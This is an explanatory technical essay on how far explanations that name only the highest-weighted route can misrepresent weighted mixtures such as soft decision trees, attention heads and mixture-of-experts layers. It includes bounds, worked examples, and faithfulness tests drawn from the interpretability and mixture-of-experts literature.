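# Explaining weighted mixtures by their top route: soft decision trees, attention and mixture-of-experts models

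## Weighted mixtures and the explanations that name one route

A weighted mixture is a computation that sends one input through several parts in parallel, multiplies each part's output by a weight, and adds the results. Many machine-learning models work this way, including the large language models behind current chatbots. People explaining these models often mention only the part with the largest weight, which is sometimes the whole computation but can also be less than half of it.

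In symbols, a mixture is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\, f_i(x), \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x) = 1.$$

The input is $x$ and the output is $y$. Each $f_i$ is a route, and $w_i(x)$ is its routing weight. The weights depend on the input, so a route that dominates for one input may have almost no weight for the next. A route's contribution to the sum is $w_i(x) f_i(x)$. A top-route explanation names only the route with the largest routing weight. The remaining weight is one minus that largest weight, and it is the share that the explanation leaves out. If the top weight is 0.6, the remaining weight is 0.4, regardless of how many other routes share it.

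Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, used this form around 1990 for a model with several "expert" networks and a separate gating network that set the weights. To keep the weights non-negative and make them sum to one, they used a function called softmax, and most mixtures since have done the same. Softmax takes a list of scores, which can be any numbers, raises $e$ to the power of each, and divides by the total:

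$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing, while doubling all three raises the top weight to about 0.87. No finite score produces a weight of exactly zero. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is the two-option case. It turns one score into a weight between 0 and 1 for one option, and the other option gets the rest.

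Argmax is much cruder. It returns only the position of the largest entry in a list, so the result is "the first" both for weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and for weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. A top-route explanation is an argmax put into words, so it also omits how far the largest weight is ahead of the others.

### Three systems that compute mixtures

An ordinary decision tree runs an input through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A soft decision tree replaces each test with a sigmoid, so that the input goes partly right and partly left at every fork. The weight of a leaf, its path probability, is the product of the branch values on the way down: 0.8 at the first fork and 0.9 at the second give 0.72. In the version that Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, describe, each leaf $\ell$ holds a fixed probability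 distribution $Q^\ell$ over the possible classes, and the mixture is

$$y = \sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x)\, Q^\ell,$$

where $P^\ell(x)$ is the path probability. The routes are the leaves. Their outputs never change after training, so everything the tree does with a particular input happens in the weights.

Attention needs a little more vocabulary. It is the central operation of the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation and that language models later took over. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each one, the hidden state. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step works on every token separately. The model adds the result of each step to the hidden state instead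 of overwriting it. In the attention step, the token under update supplies a query vector $q$, and every token it can attend to supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$:

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, stops the scores from growing with that dimension. The routes are the attended tokens. Each layer computes several of these mixtures in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. The encoder of the original model (the half that processes the source sentence) had six layers with eight heads each, so it computed 48 mixtures for each token. "The most-attended token" is therefore defined only for a specific layer and head.

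A mixture-of-experts layer changes the feed-forward step. In place of one feed-forward network it has several parallel ones, the experts, and a small network called the router scores the experts for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave the idea its modern form, and their motive was economy: an expert with a weight of zero needs no computing, so a model can own thousands of experts and run a handful. With $E_i$ for the experts, $s_i$ for the router's scores and $T(x)$ for the set of the $k$ highest-scored experts, the layer computes

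$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} \operatorname{softmax}_i\big((s_j(x))_{j \in T(x)}\big)\, E_i(x).$$

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) presents a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. Each layer runs two experts per token, so the model uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for any one token. Mixtures of experts have since become standard among frontier models. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), all of the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis used this design.

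How to read a weight depends on how many routes run, which varies between designs. Dense gating runs every expert, while top-k routing runs only the $k$ highest-scoring ones and applies the softmax to their scores alone, so their weights sum to 1. For example, if dense gating gives the top expert 0.40, the second 0.30 and the other six 0.30 between them, the same scores give the top two experts 0.57 and 0.43 when $k = 2$. When $k = 1$, the top expert's weight is 1 because, as Tran, Bui and colleagues note in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025), the weights collapse to a single entry. The top weight therefore rises from 0.40 to 1 although the router's preference is the same in all three cases. The higher weight correctly measures the top expert's share of what ran, since experts that didn't run contributed nothing, but it is a poor guide to how strongly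 the router favoured that expert over all the others.

### A chance of being chosen, or a share of a sum

A list of non-negative numbers that sum to one looks like a set of probabilities, which causes a lot of confusion. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) is unusually clear about what such numbers can mean. Its model writes captions for images, and at each word it gives a weight to every location in the image. The weight can be interpreted as the probability that the location is the right place to look, or as the location's relative importance in a blend of all locations. Xu, Ba and colleagues built a "hard" version, which draws a single location at random according to the weights, and a "soft" version, which takes the weighted sum of all locations.

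A two-route example shows what separates them. Let route A output 10 and route B output 0, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

Suppose route A outputs 10 and has weight 0.7, while route B outputs 0 and has weight 0.3. If the weights are probabilities, the model outputs 10 on about 70% of runs and 0 on the rest. If they are shares, it outputs 7 every time, which neither route does on its own. The two readings are easy to confuse because the long-run average is 7 in both cases. For a single output, "route A produced this" fully accounts for where a 10 came from in the first model, but in the second it leaves out that the output would have been 10 if A had all the weight.

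The gap widens when another computation uses the output. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the output exceeds 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model that draws a route sets off the alarm 70% of the time, the model that sums never does, and a third model, which always takes the argmax, does every time. The average of a function over random choices generally differs from the function applied to the average, unless the function is linear. Xu and colleagues show that in their own network, passing the blended vector forward approximates averaging over all the possible choices, though their argument for the hidden state holds only to first order.

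The probability reading still has respectable origins. Jacobs and Jordan's model outputs a weighted sum, but they justified their training method by supposing that one of several rules had generated each training example, with each rule's gating weight as its probability. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes its weighted sum over source words as an "expected annotation", an average over the possible matches between source and target words. That description is statistically fair, but it becomes misleading when a reader concludes that one source word was the true match and that the other weights reflect uncertainty about which one.

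Their own example shows why. To translate "the man" into French, a system has to choose between *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* for "the", and the choice depends on the following word. A one-to-one match would pair *l'* with "the" alone. The model put weight on both "the" and "man" and correctly produced *l'homme*. The weight was split because the translation depended on both words, not because the model was undecided between them.

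### Why people name the top route

Explanations name one route partly because this keeps them short. Frosst and Hinton say that averaging over all leaves makes the explanation of a prediction exponentially more complex, because it involves the filters at every node of the tree, while a single leaf involves only the filters on its own path. Readers also want short explanations. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), which draws on research in the social sciences, people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes and let the listener fill in the others.

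Experiments partly support this preference. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that Read and Marcus-Newhall gave participants stories with several events to explain, and that participants preferred explanations with fewer causes. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* describes one of the stories, in which a woman has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. Participants preferred "she is pregnant" to the combination of no exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. But pregnancy accounts for all three symptoms, while a route with a weight of 0.4 is more like mononucleosis, a single cause that explains only part of what happened. The symptom-checker study also cites experiments in natural settings where more complex explanations left people more satisfied, so the preference for simplicity may be partly a product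 of the laboratory.

The top route also looks like a reason, especially once it has a label. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) traces a sentence about a film through the first layer of a mixture-of-experts model that runs two experts per token. The word "film" goes to an expert whose typical tokens are "film" and "movie", with a weight of 0.95. Naming only that expert leaves out 5% of the weight, and few people would object. The word "The" splits 0.77 to 0.23. The word "in" splits evenly between two preposition experts, so the later decimals decide which is the top route. "The token went to expert X" reads equally well in all three cases, even though it leaves out about half the weight for "in".

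Researchers also explain weighted mixtures by their top route. Jiang and colleagues illustrate Mixtral's routing with passages of text in which each token is coloured by its first-choice expert, although two experts process every token. Ye and colleagues track only the top expert throughout their analysis. For attention, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, describe the usual procedure as finding the positions with the highest weights and offering the words there as the basis of the decision. They add that this assumes the weights faithfully measure importance, which researchers have disputed at length.

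In this literature, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a correct answer, but none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

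Some evidence supports that worry. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which persuasive explanations of an AI's predictions appeared to make people rely on the predictions more, without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. So the fact that people readily accept a top-route explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

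A common partial check is fidelity, which for a mixture is the fraction of inputs on which the top route alone gives the same answer as the full sum. Fidelity is worth measuring, but it is weaker than faithfulness. Suppose three routes have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and all favour the label "cat". The top route alone also gives "cat", so the input counts towards fidelity, even though 60% of the weight behind "cat" came from routes the explanation omits.

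Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any explanation simpler than the model, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree, which may vary between inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect tests that can disagree. A single mixture is easier than most cases, because anyone running the model can record all the mixture's weights and outputs and compute exactly what a top-route explanation omits from its sum. It is much harder to establish how that omission affects the model's final answer many layers later.

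### Answering with the top route, or only describing the model by it

Some models output the result of a single route instead of the weighted sum discussed so far. Frosst and Hinton's tree can predict either by averaging the leaves or by using only the leaf with the greatest path probability. They chose the single leaf, accepting marginally lower accuracy for a shorter explanation. In that model the entire answer comes from the top leaf, even if its path probability is only 0.3. Likewise, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer with $k = 1$ comes entirely from the top expert. The other routes affect which one is selected, but their outputs don't enter the result.

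Unlike Frosst and Hinton's tree, Mixtral computes two experts and adds their outputs. Its developers drew the first-choice colouring afterwards. If we left the weights as they are and replaced the output of every route except the top one with noise, the tree would return exactly the same prediction, but Mixtral's hidden states would change at every token in every layer.

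## How far the top route can differ from the whole mixture

The top routing weight limits how far the mixture can be from the top route when every route outputs a probability distribution. If routes output vectors or raw scores instead, the weight alone sets no such limit, and a route with a tenth of the weight can determine the answer.

### Mixtures of probability distributions

Frosst and Hinton's soft tree is the simple case, because each leaf holds a distribution over the classes. Write $q_1$ for the top route's distribution and $w_1$ for its weight. The other routes combine into a single distribution $r$, which is their average after we rescale their weights to sum to one:

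$$p = w_1 q_1 + (1-w_1)\, r, \qquad r = \sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{w_i}{1-w_1}\, q_i.$$

A standard measure of the gap between two distributions is the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, and for a finite list of classes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no class in common. Subtracting $q_1$ from both sides of the mixture gives $p - q_1 = (1-w_1)(r - q_1)$, so

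$$d(p, q_1) = (1-w_1)\, d(r, q_1) \le 1 - w_1.$$

The gap therefore cannot exceed the remaining weight. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove the same inequality for contaminated data, where a share $\varepsilon$ of the observations comes from an unknown source instead of the assumed distribution. Their $\varepsilon$ corresponds to the remaining weight here.

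Suppose the top route gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the other routes average 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the top weight is 0.8. The mixture is then 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. Its distance from the top route is 0.12, which is below the limit of 0.2 because the top route and the others partly overlap. The distance would be 0.2 if they gave probability to entirely different classes, and zero at any weight if they agreed completely.

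*LiME* (2026) criticises top-k routing for running the same number of experts whether the top expert has 90% of the weight or 15%. The gap between the top route and the whole mixture can be as large as 0.1 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

### When the label has to agree

Often the only question is whether the top route gives the same label as the mixture. Let A be the top route's most probable class, and let $m$ be its margin, the difference between the probabilities of its first and second classes. Against any rival class B, the top route adds at least $w_1 m$ to A's lead in the mixture. The other routes do the most damage if they put all their probability on B, which takes away $1 - w_1$. So

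$$p(A) - p(B) \ge w_1 m - (1-w_1),$$

and the right-hand side is positive exactly when

$$w_1 > \frac{1}{1+m}.$$

A route that gives A a probability of 1 has a margin of 1, so any weight above one half guarantees that the mixture also predicts A. A margin of 0.5 needs a weight above 0.67, a margin of 0.2 needs 0.83, and a margin of 0.05 needs 0.95. At a weight of one half or less, no margin can guarantee the label. With only two classes, the rule simplifies, and the mixture is guaranteed to predict A if the top route's weight times its probability for A exceeds one half.

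The condition is strict because it is based on the worst case for the other routes, and the top route and the mixture will still give the same label for many inputs that fail it. But the worst case can occur with ordinary weights. For example, if the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first route gives A a probability of 1 while the other two give B a probability of 1, the top route's answer is A but the mixture gives B a probability of 0.6. These are the same weights as in the earlier "cat" example, where all three routes agreed, so the two cases can't be distinguished by their weights.

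### The most probable hypothesis and the average

Statisticians encountered this problem well before routers existed. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* uses the same three numbers as the probabilities of three hypotheses, given some training data. The most probable hypothesis classifies a new case as positive, but the other two classify it as negative, so the most probable classification is negative, with probability 0.6. Mitchell calls a system that takes the weighted average over all hypotheses a Bayes optimal classifier. No other method with the same hypotheses and prior knowledge can beat it on average.

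Mitchell also points out that the averaged predictions may not match those of any single hypothesis. For example, with the weights above, suppose that for three inputs the first route gives A, B, B, the second gives B, A, B, and the third gives B, B, A. The weighted vote is B for all three inputs, but each route gives A for one of them.

Mitchell's weights are the probabilities that each hypothesis is correct, which is why averaging with them is optimal. A router's weights come from training and may be poor guides to which expert is right, so the argument is not evidence that a routed model's sum is better than its top route. It does show that, even under ideal conditions, the route with the most weight may not give the answer with the most total weight.

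### The effective number of routes

The top weight doesn't reveal how the rest of the weight is spread. A common summary is the effective number of routes,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

$N$ equals 1 when one route has all the weight and $n$ when $n$ routes share it equally. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have squares of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to 0.34, so $N$ is 1/0.34, or about 2.9. If the top route has a weight of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each, $N$ is about 6.0. *DirMoE* (2026) applies the sum of squares directly to expert routing, under the name Simpson index. For $E$ experts, the index lies between $1/E$ and 1, and higher values mean more concentrated routing.

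*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) uses the same formula to count the input features that matter at each fork of a soft tree. On a dataset of wines with 13 attributes, Yang's training method cut the effective number of features from 8.94 to 1.54. This makes each fork easier to read, but it is not evidence that fewer leaves contribute to the output.

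Some papers use a version based on entropy instead:

$$N_H = \exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i \log w_i\Big).$$

The two versions agree when the weights are equal, and they nearly agree for 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where $N_H$ is about 3.0. They differ a lot when there are many small weights, as in the example with sixty minor routes, where $N_H$ is about 23 and the squared version is 6.0. A reported "effective number of experts" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

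*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the entropy version, $N_H$, for two forms of a seven-expert model. The average per input was 1.88 in one and 3.25 in the other, with no significant difference in accuracy. Since no weight is larger than $w_1$, $N_H$ is at least $1/w_1$, and so $w_1$ is at least $1/N_H$. Averaged over inputs, the top weight must therefore have been at least 0.53 in the first model and at least 0.31 in the second. A top weight of 0.53 is only just above one half, so it guarantees the label only if the top route's margin is close to 1 and the model mixes probabilities.

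The effective number also depends on whether researchers average over the dataset before or after calculating it. If a model sends half its inputs entirely to one expert and the other half entirely to another, the effective number is 1 for every input, but 2 if researchers average the weights over the dataset first. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) distinguishes these as "local" and "global" usage, and adds that both describe how concentrated the weights are, not how many experts ran. A top-route explanation concerns one input, so only the local figure is relevant to it.

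### How weight shrinks along a path

The routing weight of a leaf in a soft tree is the product of the shares along its path. Each share is below one, so the weight shrinks quickly as the tree gets deeper. The table below assumes a tree with eight levels and 256 leaves, in which every fork sends the same share to its heavier branch.

| Share at each fork | Weight of the top leaf | Remaining weight | Effective number of leaves |
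|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 22 |

Someone reading a path through the tree would probably accept a fork that sends 80% of the input one way as decisive. After eight such forks, however, the top leaf has only 17% of the weight. That is still four times the weight of any other leaf, so the argmax is clear, but the explanation leaves out five sixths of the total weight. To keep more than half the weight over eight forks, the geometric mean of the shares along the path must exceed about 0.917.

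Following the heavier branch at each fork may not lead to the heaviest leaf. Suppose the first fork splits 0.6 to 0.4. The heavier side then splits evenly, giving two leaves of 0.3. The lighter side splits 0.9 to 0.1, giving a leaf of 0.36, so the heaviest leaf is on the side that got less weight at the first fork. Finding it reliably requires comparing the product of the branch weights along the path to each leaf.

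The top leaf's label may still be right in most cases, because many of the other leaves may hold similar distributions. In that case, $d(r, q_1)$ is small and the lost weight has little effect. Measuring a trained tree would show how often its top leaf agrees with the whole tree.

### When the outputs are vectors

The total variation bound works because two distributions can never be more than 1 apart. Attention heads and expert layers add up vectors, and vectors can be any distance apart. The same subtraction as before gives

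$$\|y - f_1\| = (1-w_1)\,\|r - f_1\|,$$

where $r$ is now the rescaled average of the other routes' vectors. If the outputs are never more than a distance $D$ apart, the gap is at most $(1-w_1)D$. Without a value for $D$, the weight says nothing about the size of the gap. Mixtral's top expert always has at least half the weight, since only two experts share it, but that is no guarantee about the layer's output.

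Suppose two routes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and output vectors of lengths 1 and 5. Their contributions to the sum then have lengths of 0.6 and 2.0. The route with less weight contributes more than three times as much, but an explanation based on weight would pick the other one. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, raised this problem for attention, where a large weight on a short vector adds very little.

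Ranking routes by the length of their contributions fixes that example, but it can't deal with cancellation. Suppose the outputs are single numbers, +1 and −1.5, with the same weights. The contributions are +0.6 and −0.6, so the mixture is zero. It would be odd to name either route as the source of this output, because the output is zero only because the two contributions cancel. Removing either one would shift the sum by 0.6.

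A better measure takes direction into account. It counts only the part of each contribution that points along the total,

$$c_i = \frac{w_i\, f_i \cdot y}{\|y\|},$$

and these parts add up exactly to the length of $y$. A route that works against the total gets a negative score. The formula still fails when the total is zero, and it treats every direction in $y$ as equally important, although the next computation may respond strongly to one direction and ignore the rest. That is a weakness of any measure that stops at the mixture. The alarm in the previous section went off only above 8, so a small change near 8 would have mattered more than a large one near 2.

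### Mixing scores before turning them into probabilities

A classifier usually produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and applies softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. A mixture can average the probabilities, as Frosst and Hinton's formula does, or average the logits and then apply softmax once. The two methods can give different labels.

In a two-route example, the top route has a weight of 0.9 and logits of 1 for A and 0 for B. The minor route has a weight of 0.1 and logits of 0 for A and 20 for B. If the model averages probabilities, the top route gives A about 0.73 and the minor route gives it almost nothing, so the mixture gives A about 0.66. The label condition guarantees that A is the mixture's top label here, because the top route's margin is 0.46, which requires a weight above 0.68. If the model averages logits instead, the totals are 0.9 for A and 2.0 for B.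 Softmax then gives B a probability of 0.75, so the mixture predicts B even though the top route favors A.

The reason is that averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Up to a constant that makes the result sum to one,

$$p(c) \propto \prod_i q_i(c)^{w_i}.$$

A route that gives a class a probability near zero pulls the whole product down, so it can almost rule out that class by itself. In the example, the minor route gives A a probability of about two in a billion. Raised to the power 0.1, that becomes about 0.13, which is still low enough to outweigh a mild preference for A.

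A guarantee is possible here too, but it depends on how large the logits get. If the top route puts A ahead by a logit gap of $g$, and no other route puts a rival ahead of A by more than $G$, the label is safe when

$$w_1 > \frac{G}{G+g}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $G = 20$, the top route would need a weight above 0.95. If a model doesn't limit its logits, no weight below 1 can guarantee in advance that the top route agrees with the whole mixture.

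Some recent models mix logits this way. Yang averages the leaves' logits and then applies softmax, and describes this as the tree's main implementation. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that adds its experts' logits, each multiplied by its routing weight. A reader who sees "path probability 0.9" in such a model can't apply the total variation bound, even though the final output is a probability distribution.

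### Tests for a top-route explanation

Fidelity, the simplest test, compares only the final answers. For a mixture of probabilities, the top route and the whole mixture must give the same answer on every input that meets the label condition, $w_1 > 1/(1+m)$. The share of such inputs is therefore an easily computed lower bound on fidelity.

Two further tests come from work on explaining text classifiers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, wanted to know whether the words that an explanation highlights had really influenced a prediction. They took the class $j$ that the model predicted from the full text and compared its probability before and after deleting words. The same comparison works for routes. Write $p_j$ for the full mixture's probability of its own predicted class, $p_j^{\text{top}}$ for the probability with only the top route, and $p_j^{-\text{top}}$ for the probability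 with every route except the top one:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_j - p_j^{\text{top}}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p_j - p_j^{-\text{top}}.$$

Sufficiency is the probability lost by keeping only the top route, and comprehensiveness is the probability lost by removing it. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name, and a high comprehensiveness score. The results below are for three mixtures in which each route gives one class a probability of 1, with the weights rescaled after each removal.

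| Weights and answers | Same label? | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 A, 0.1 B | yes | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 A, 0.3 A, 0.3 A | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 A, 0.3 B, 0.3 B | no | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The top-route explanation does well on every test in the first row. In the second row, the top route is enough to produce A but isn't needed, because the other two routes would have given A without it. Its comprehensiveness is therefore zero, even though it supplied 40% of the probability. In the third row, removing the top route raises the mixture's probability of B, so comprehensiveness is negative. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counterintuitive if the removed part was really the reason for the prediction.

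Removing a route can mean setting its contribution to zero, which also shrinks the total, or rescaling the remaining weights, as in the table. In a top-k layer, it can also mean letting the next expert in line take the empty place. These choices can give different results for the same expert, and running fewer experts than in training raises the same issue. Keeping only the top route is just as ambiguous for vectors, since its output can keep its original weight or be given a weight of 1. The edited total may also be unlike anything later layers received in training, so the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar and not because it lacks that route's information. Kim and colleagues replace masked input features with their average value instead of deleting them, and researchers can do the same with a route's output.

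The scores also need a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues test models on FEVER, a task that involves checking claims against source texts. Keeping only the words that a gradient-based method ranked highest lowered the model's predicted probability by 0.136, averaged over several cut-offs. Keeping random words lowered it by 0.122, so a result that looks fairly good on its own was slightly worse than random. Kim and colleagues report their scores as differences from random masking. For one unmodified model, removing the input features that the explanation picked gave a comprehensiveness score of 19.0, compared with 5.8 for removing random features.

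A fair comparison needs a random route matched to the top route in weight. A route drawn at random usually has a much smaller weight, so removing it would do less damage even if all the experts were interchangeable. When the test keeps a single route, the random route should get the same weight that the top route gets. When the test removes a route, there may be no other route with enough weight to match it, so researchers can remove a random group whose weights add up to roughly the same amount. If the outputs are vectors, the lengths of the contributions should also match, or the result may only reflect that one vector was longer.

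## How training makes routes compete or cooperate

Training can leave one mixture with nearly all its weight on a single route and another with its weight spread over several, even if both compute the same formula. Much depends on the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, compared two losses for a set of experts with a gating network. With $d$ for the correct output, $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ for its routing weight, the losses are

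$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\|d - \sum_i p_i o_i\Big\|^2, \qquad E_{\text{each}} = \sum_i p_i\, \|d - o_i\|^2.$$

The first loss is the error of the weighted sum, and the second is the average of the experts' individual errors. Suppose the correct output is 0 and two equally weighted experts output +1 and −1. Their weighted sum is 0, so the first loss is 0. Each expert is off by 1, so the second loss is 1.

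Only the blended loss trains experts to correct one another's errors. If the first expert's output drifts from +1 to +1.4, the weighted sum becomes 0.2, and training on the blended loss lowers both outputs, even though the second expert's −1 is already too low on its own. Jacobs and colleagues call this cooperation and say it tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case. Under the second loss, each expert has to produce the whole answer, so the experts compete for weight.

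The two losses differ by exactly the spread of the experts' outputs around the weighted sum $y$:

$$E_{\text{each}} = E_{\text{blend}} + \sum_i p_i\, \|o_i - y\|^2.$$

A small $E_{\text{each}}$ means that the top route's output is close to the whole mixture, because no term in the spread can be negative. A small $E_{\text{blend}}$ doesn't guarantee this, since it was 0 in the example even though both experts' outputs were a distance of 1 from the sum.

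Now keep the outputs at +1 and −1 but make the correct answer 0.2.

| Weight on the +1 expert | Blended error | Average of separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The blended loss is lowest at a split of 0.6 to 0.4. The other loss, $E_{\text{each}}$, keeps falling until the better expert has all the weight, although the model's answer is then worse. With the experts held fixed, $E_{\text{each}}$ is a weighted average of their errors, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the expert with the smallest error.

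Jacobs and colleagues actually trained with a third loss, which also makes experts compete:

$$E_{\text{mix}} = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d-o_i\|^2}.$$

$E_{\text{mix}}$ works better early in training. Suppose two equally weighted experts are at distances of 1.5 and 3 from the correct answer. $E_{\text{each}}$ pulls the worse expert toward the answer twice as hard as the better one, while $E_{\text{mix}}$ pulls the better one nearly fifteen times as hard as the worse one. An early lead therefore grows quickly under $E_{\text{mix}}$.

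In their test, mixtures of four or eight simple experts learned to tell four vowels apart. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with weights of effectively zero. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used the same kind of loss on ten vowels and reported that the trained gate nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1. Describing the model by its top route, as they did, therefore leaves out very little. In a typical case, one expert was the top route for 84% of the male speakers and another for 87% of the children.

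Even so, these models added up their experts' outputs. The loss treats the gate as if it picked one expert at random, but Jacobs and colleagues scored the vowel answers on the weighted average of all the experts. Raffa Ugolini, Tanelli and Breschi (2025), in *CoCoAFusE*, show how much the two readings can differ. In one example, two experts predict bell curves centred on −2 and 3, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Picking an expert at random gives a distribution with two peaks and very little between them, while blending the experts' means and variances gives a single peak at 1.

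Training Frosst and Hinton's soft tree also compares each leaf's prediction with the correct answer separately. In language models that run two or more experts per token, training encourages the experts to cooperate, because it scores only the final prediction, which depends on the sum of their outputs. The second expert can therefore learn to correct the first, so a modest weight doesn't mean the model could do without it.

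### The gate's weight and an expert's responsibility

In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, Jordan and Jacobs arrange the gates in a tree. The top gate divides the weight between clusters of experts, and a gate below it divides each cluster's share among its members. An expert's weight is the product of the gate weights along its path, as in a soft decision tree with fixed distributions at its leaves, but here the leaves are networks that respond to the input.

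Their later paper, Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The gate computes its weight $g_i$ from the input alone. Once the correct answer $y$ is known, Bayes' rule gives each expert a responsibility, which also takes into account the probability $P_i(y)$ that the expert had assigned to that answer:

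$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, P_i(y)}{\sum_j g_j\, P_j(y)}.$$

Suppose the gate weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the experts assigned probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to the correct answer. The products are 0.07 and 0.27, and dividing each by their sum gives responsibilities of about 0.21 and 0.79. The second expert is therefore much more likely to have produced the answer, if one of the two did, even though the first had more weight in the prediction.

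Jacobs (2008) explains in *Mixtures-of-Experts* that training moves each gate weight towards the matching expert's responsibility for an example, and that each expert learns from the example in proportion to its responsibility. Usually only one expert has a large responsibility for an example, so only that expert learns it, and the gate favours that expert more the next time.

Training doesn't always end with one weight near 1. The gate stops changing when its weights match the responsibilities on average. Suppose the same input leads to +1 in 70% of the training examples and −1 in the rest, and each outcome has an expert that predicts it precisely. The gate then settles near 0.7 and 0.3, which are good estimates of the two probabilities. But a model that outputs the weighted sum would predict 0.4, a value that never occurs.

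An explanation of a prediction has to use the gate weight, because the responsibility depends on the correct answer, which isn't available when the prediction is made. Responsibilities can also make a model's splits look sharper than they are. Jordan and Jacobs plotted them for a tree of 16 experts that learned the movements of a simulated robot arm. At each fork, most values began near 0.5 and moved close to 0 or 1 during training. Jordan and Jacobs interpret this as the splits becoming sharper, which is reasonable, but the gate weights at the same forks may have been less extreme.

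Upper forks also tended to sharpen before lower ones. A cluster's responsibility scales how much each expert in it learns, so experts in the same cluster start out similar and separate later. Until they have fully separated, an explanation that names the cluster may therefore be accurate when one that names a single expert is not.

### What sharpens or flattens the weights

The size of the gate's parameters affects how sharply it splits inputs between experts, even without any special setting. Jordan and Jacobs show that with two experts, the split depends on the difference between the gate's two parameter vectors. A large difference makes the boundary almost hard, while a difference of zero weights both experts equally for every input.

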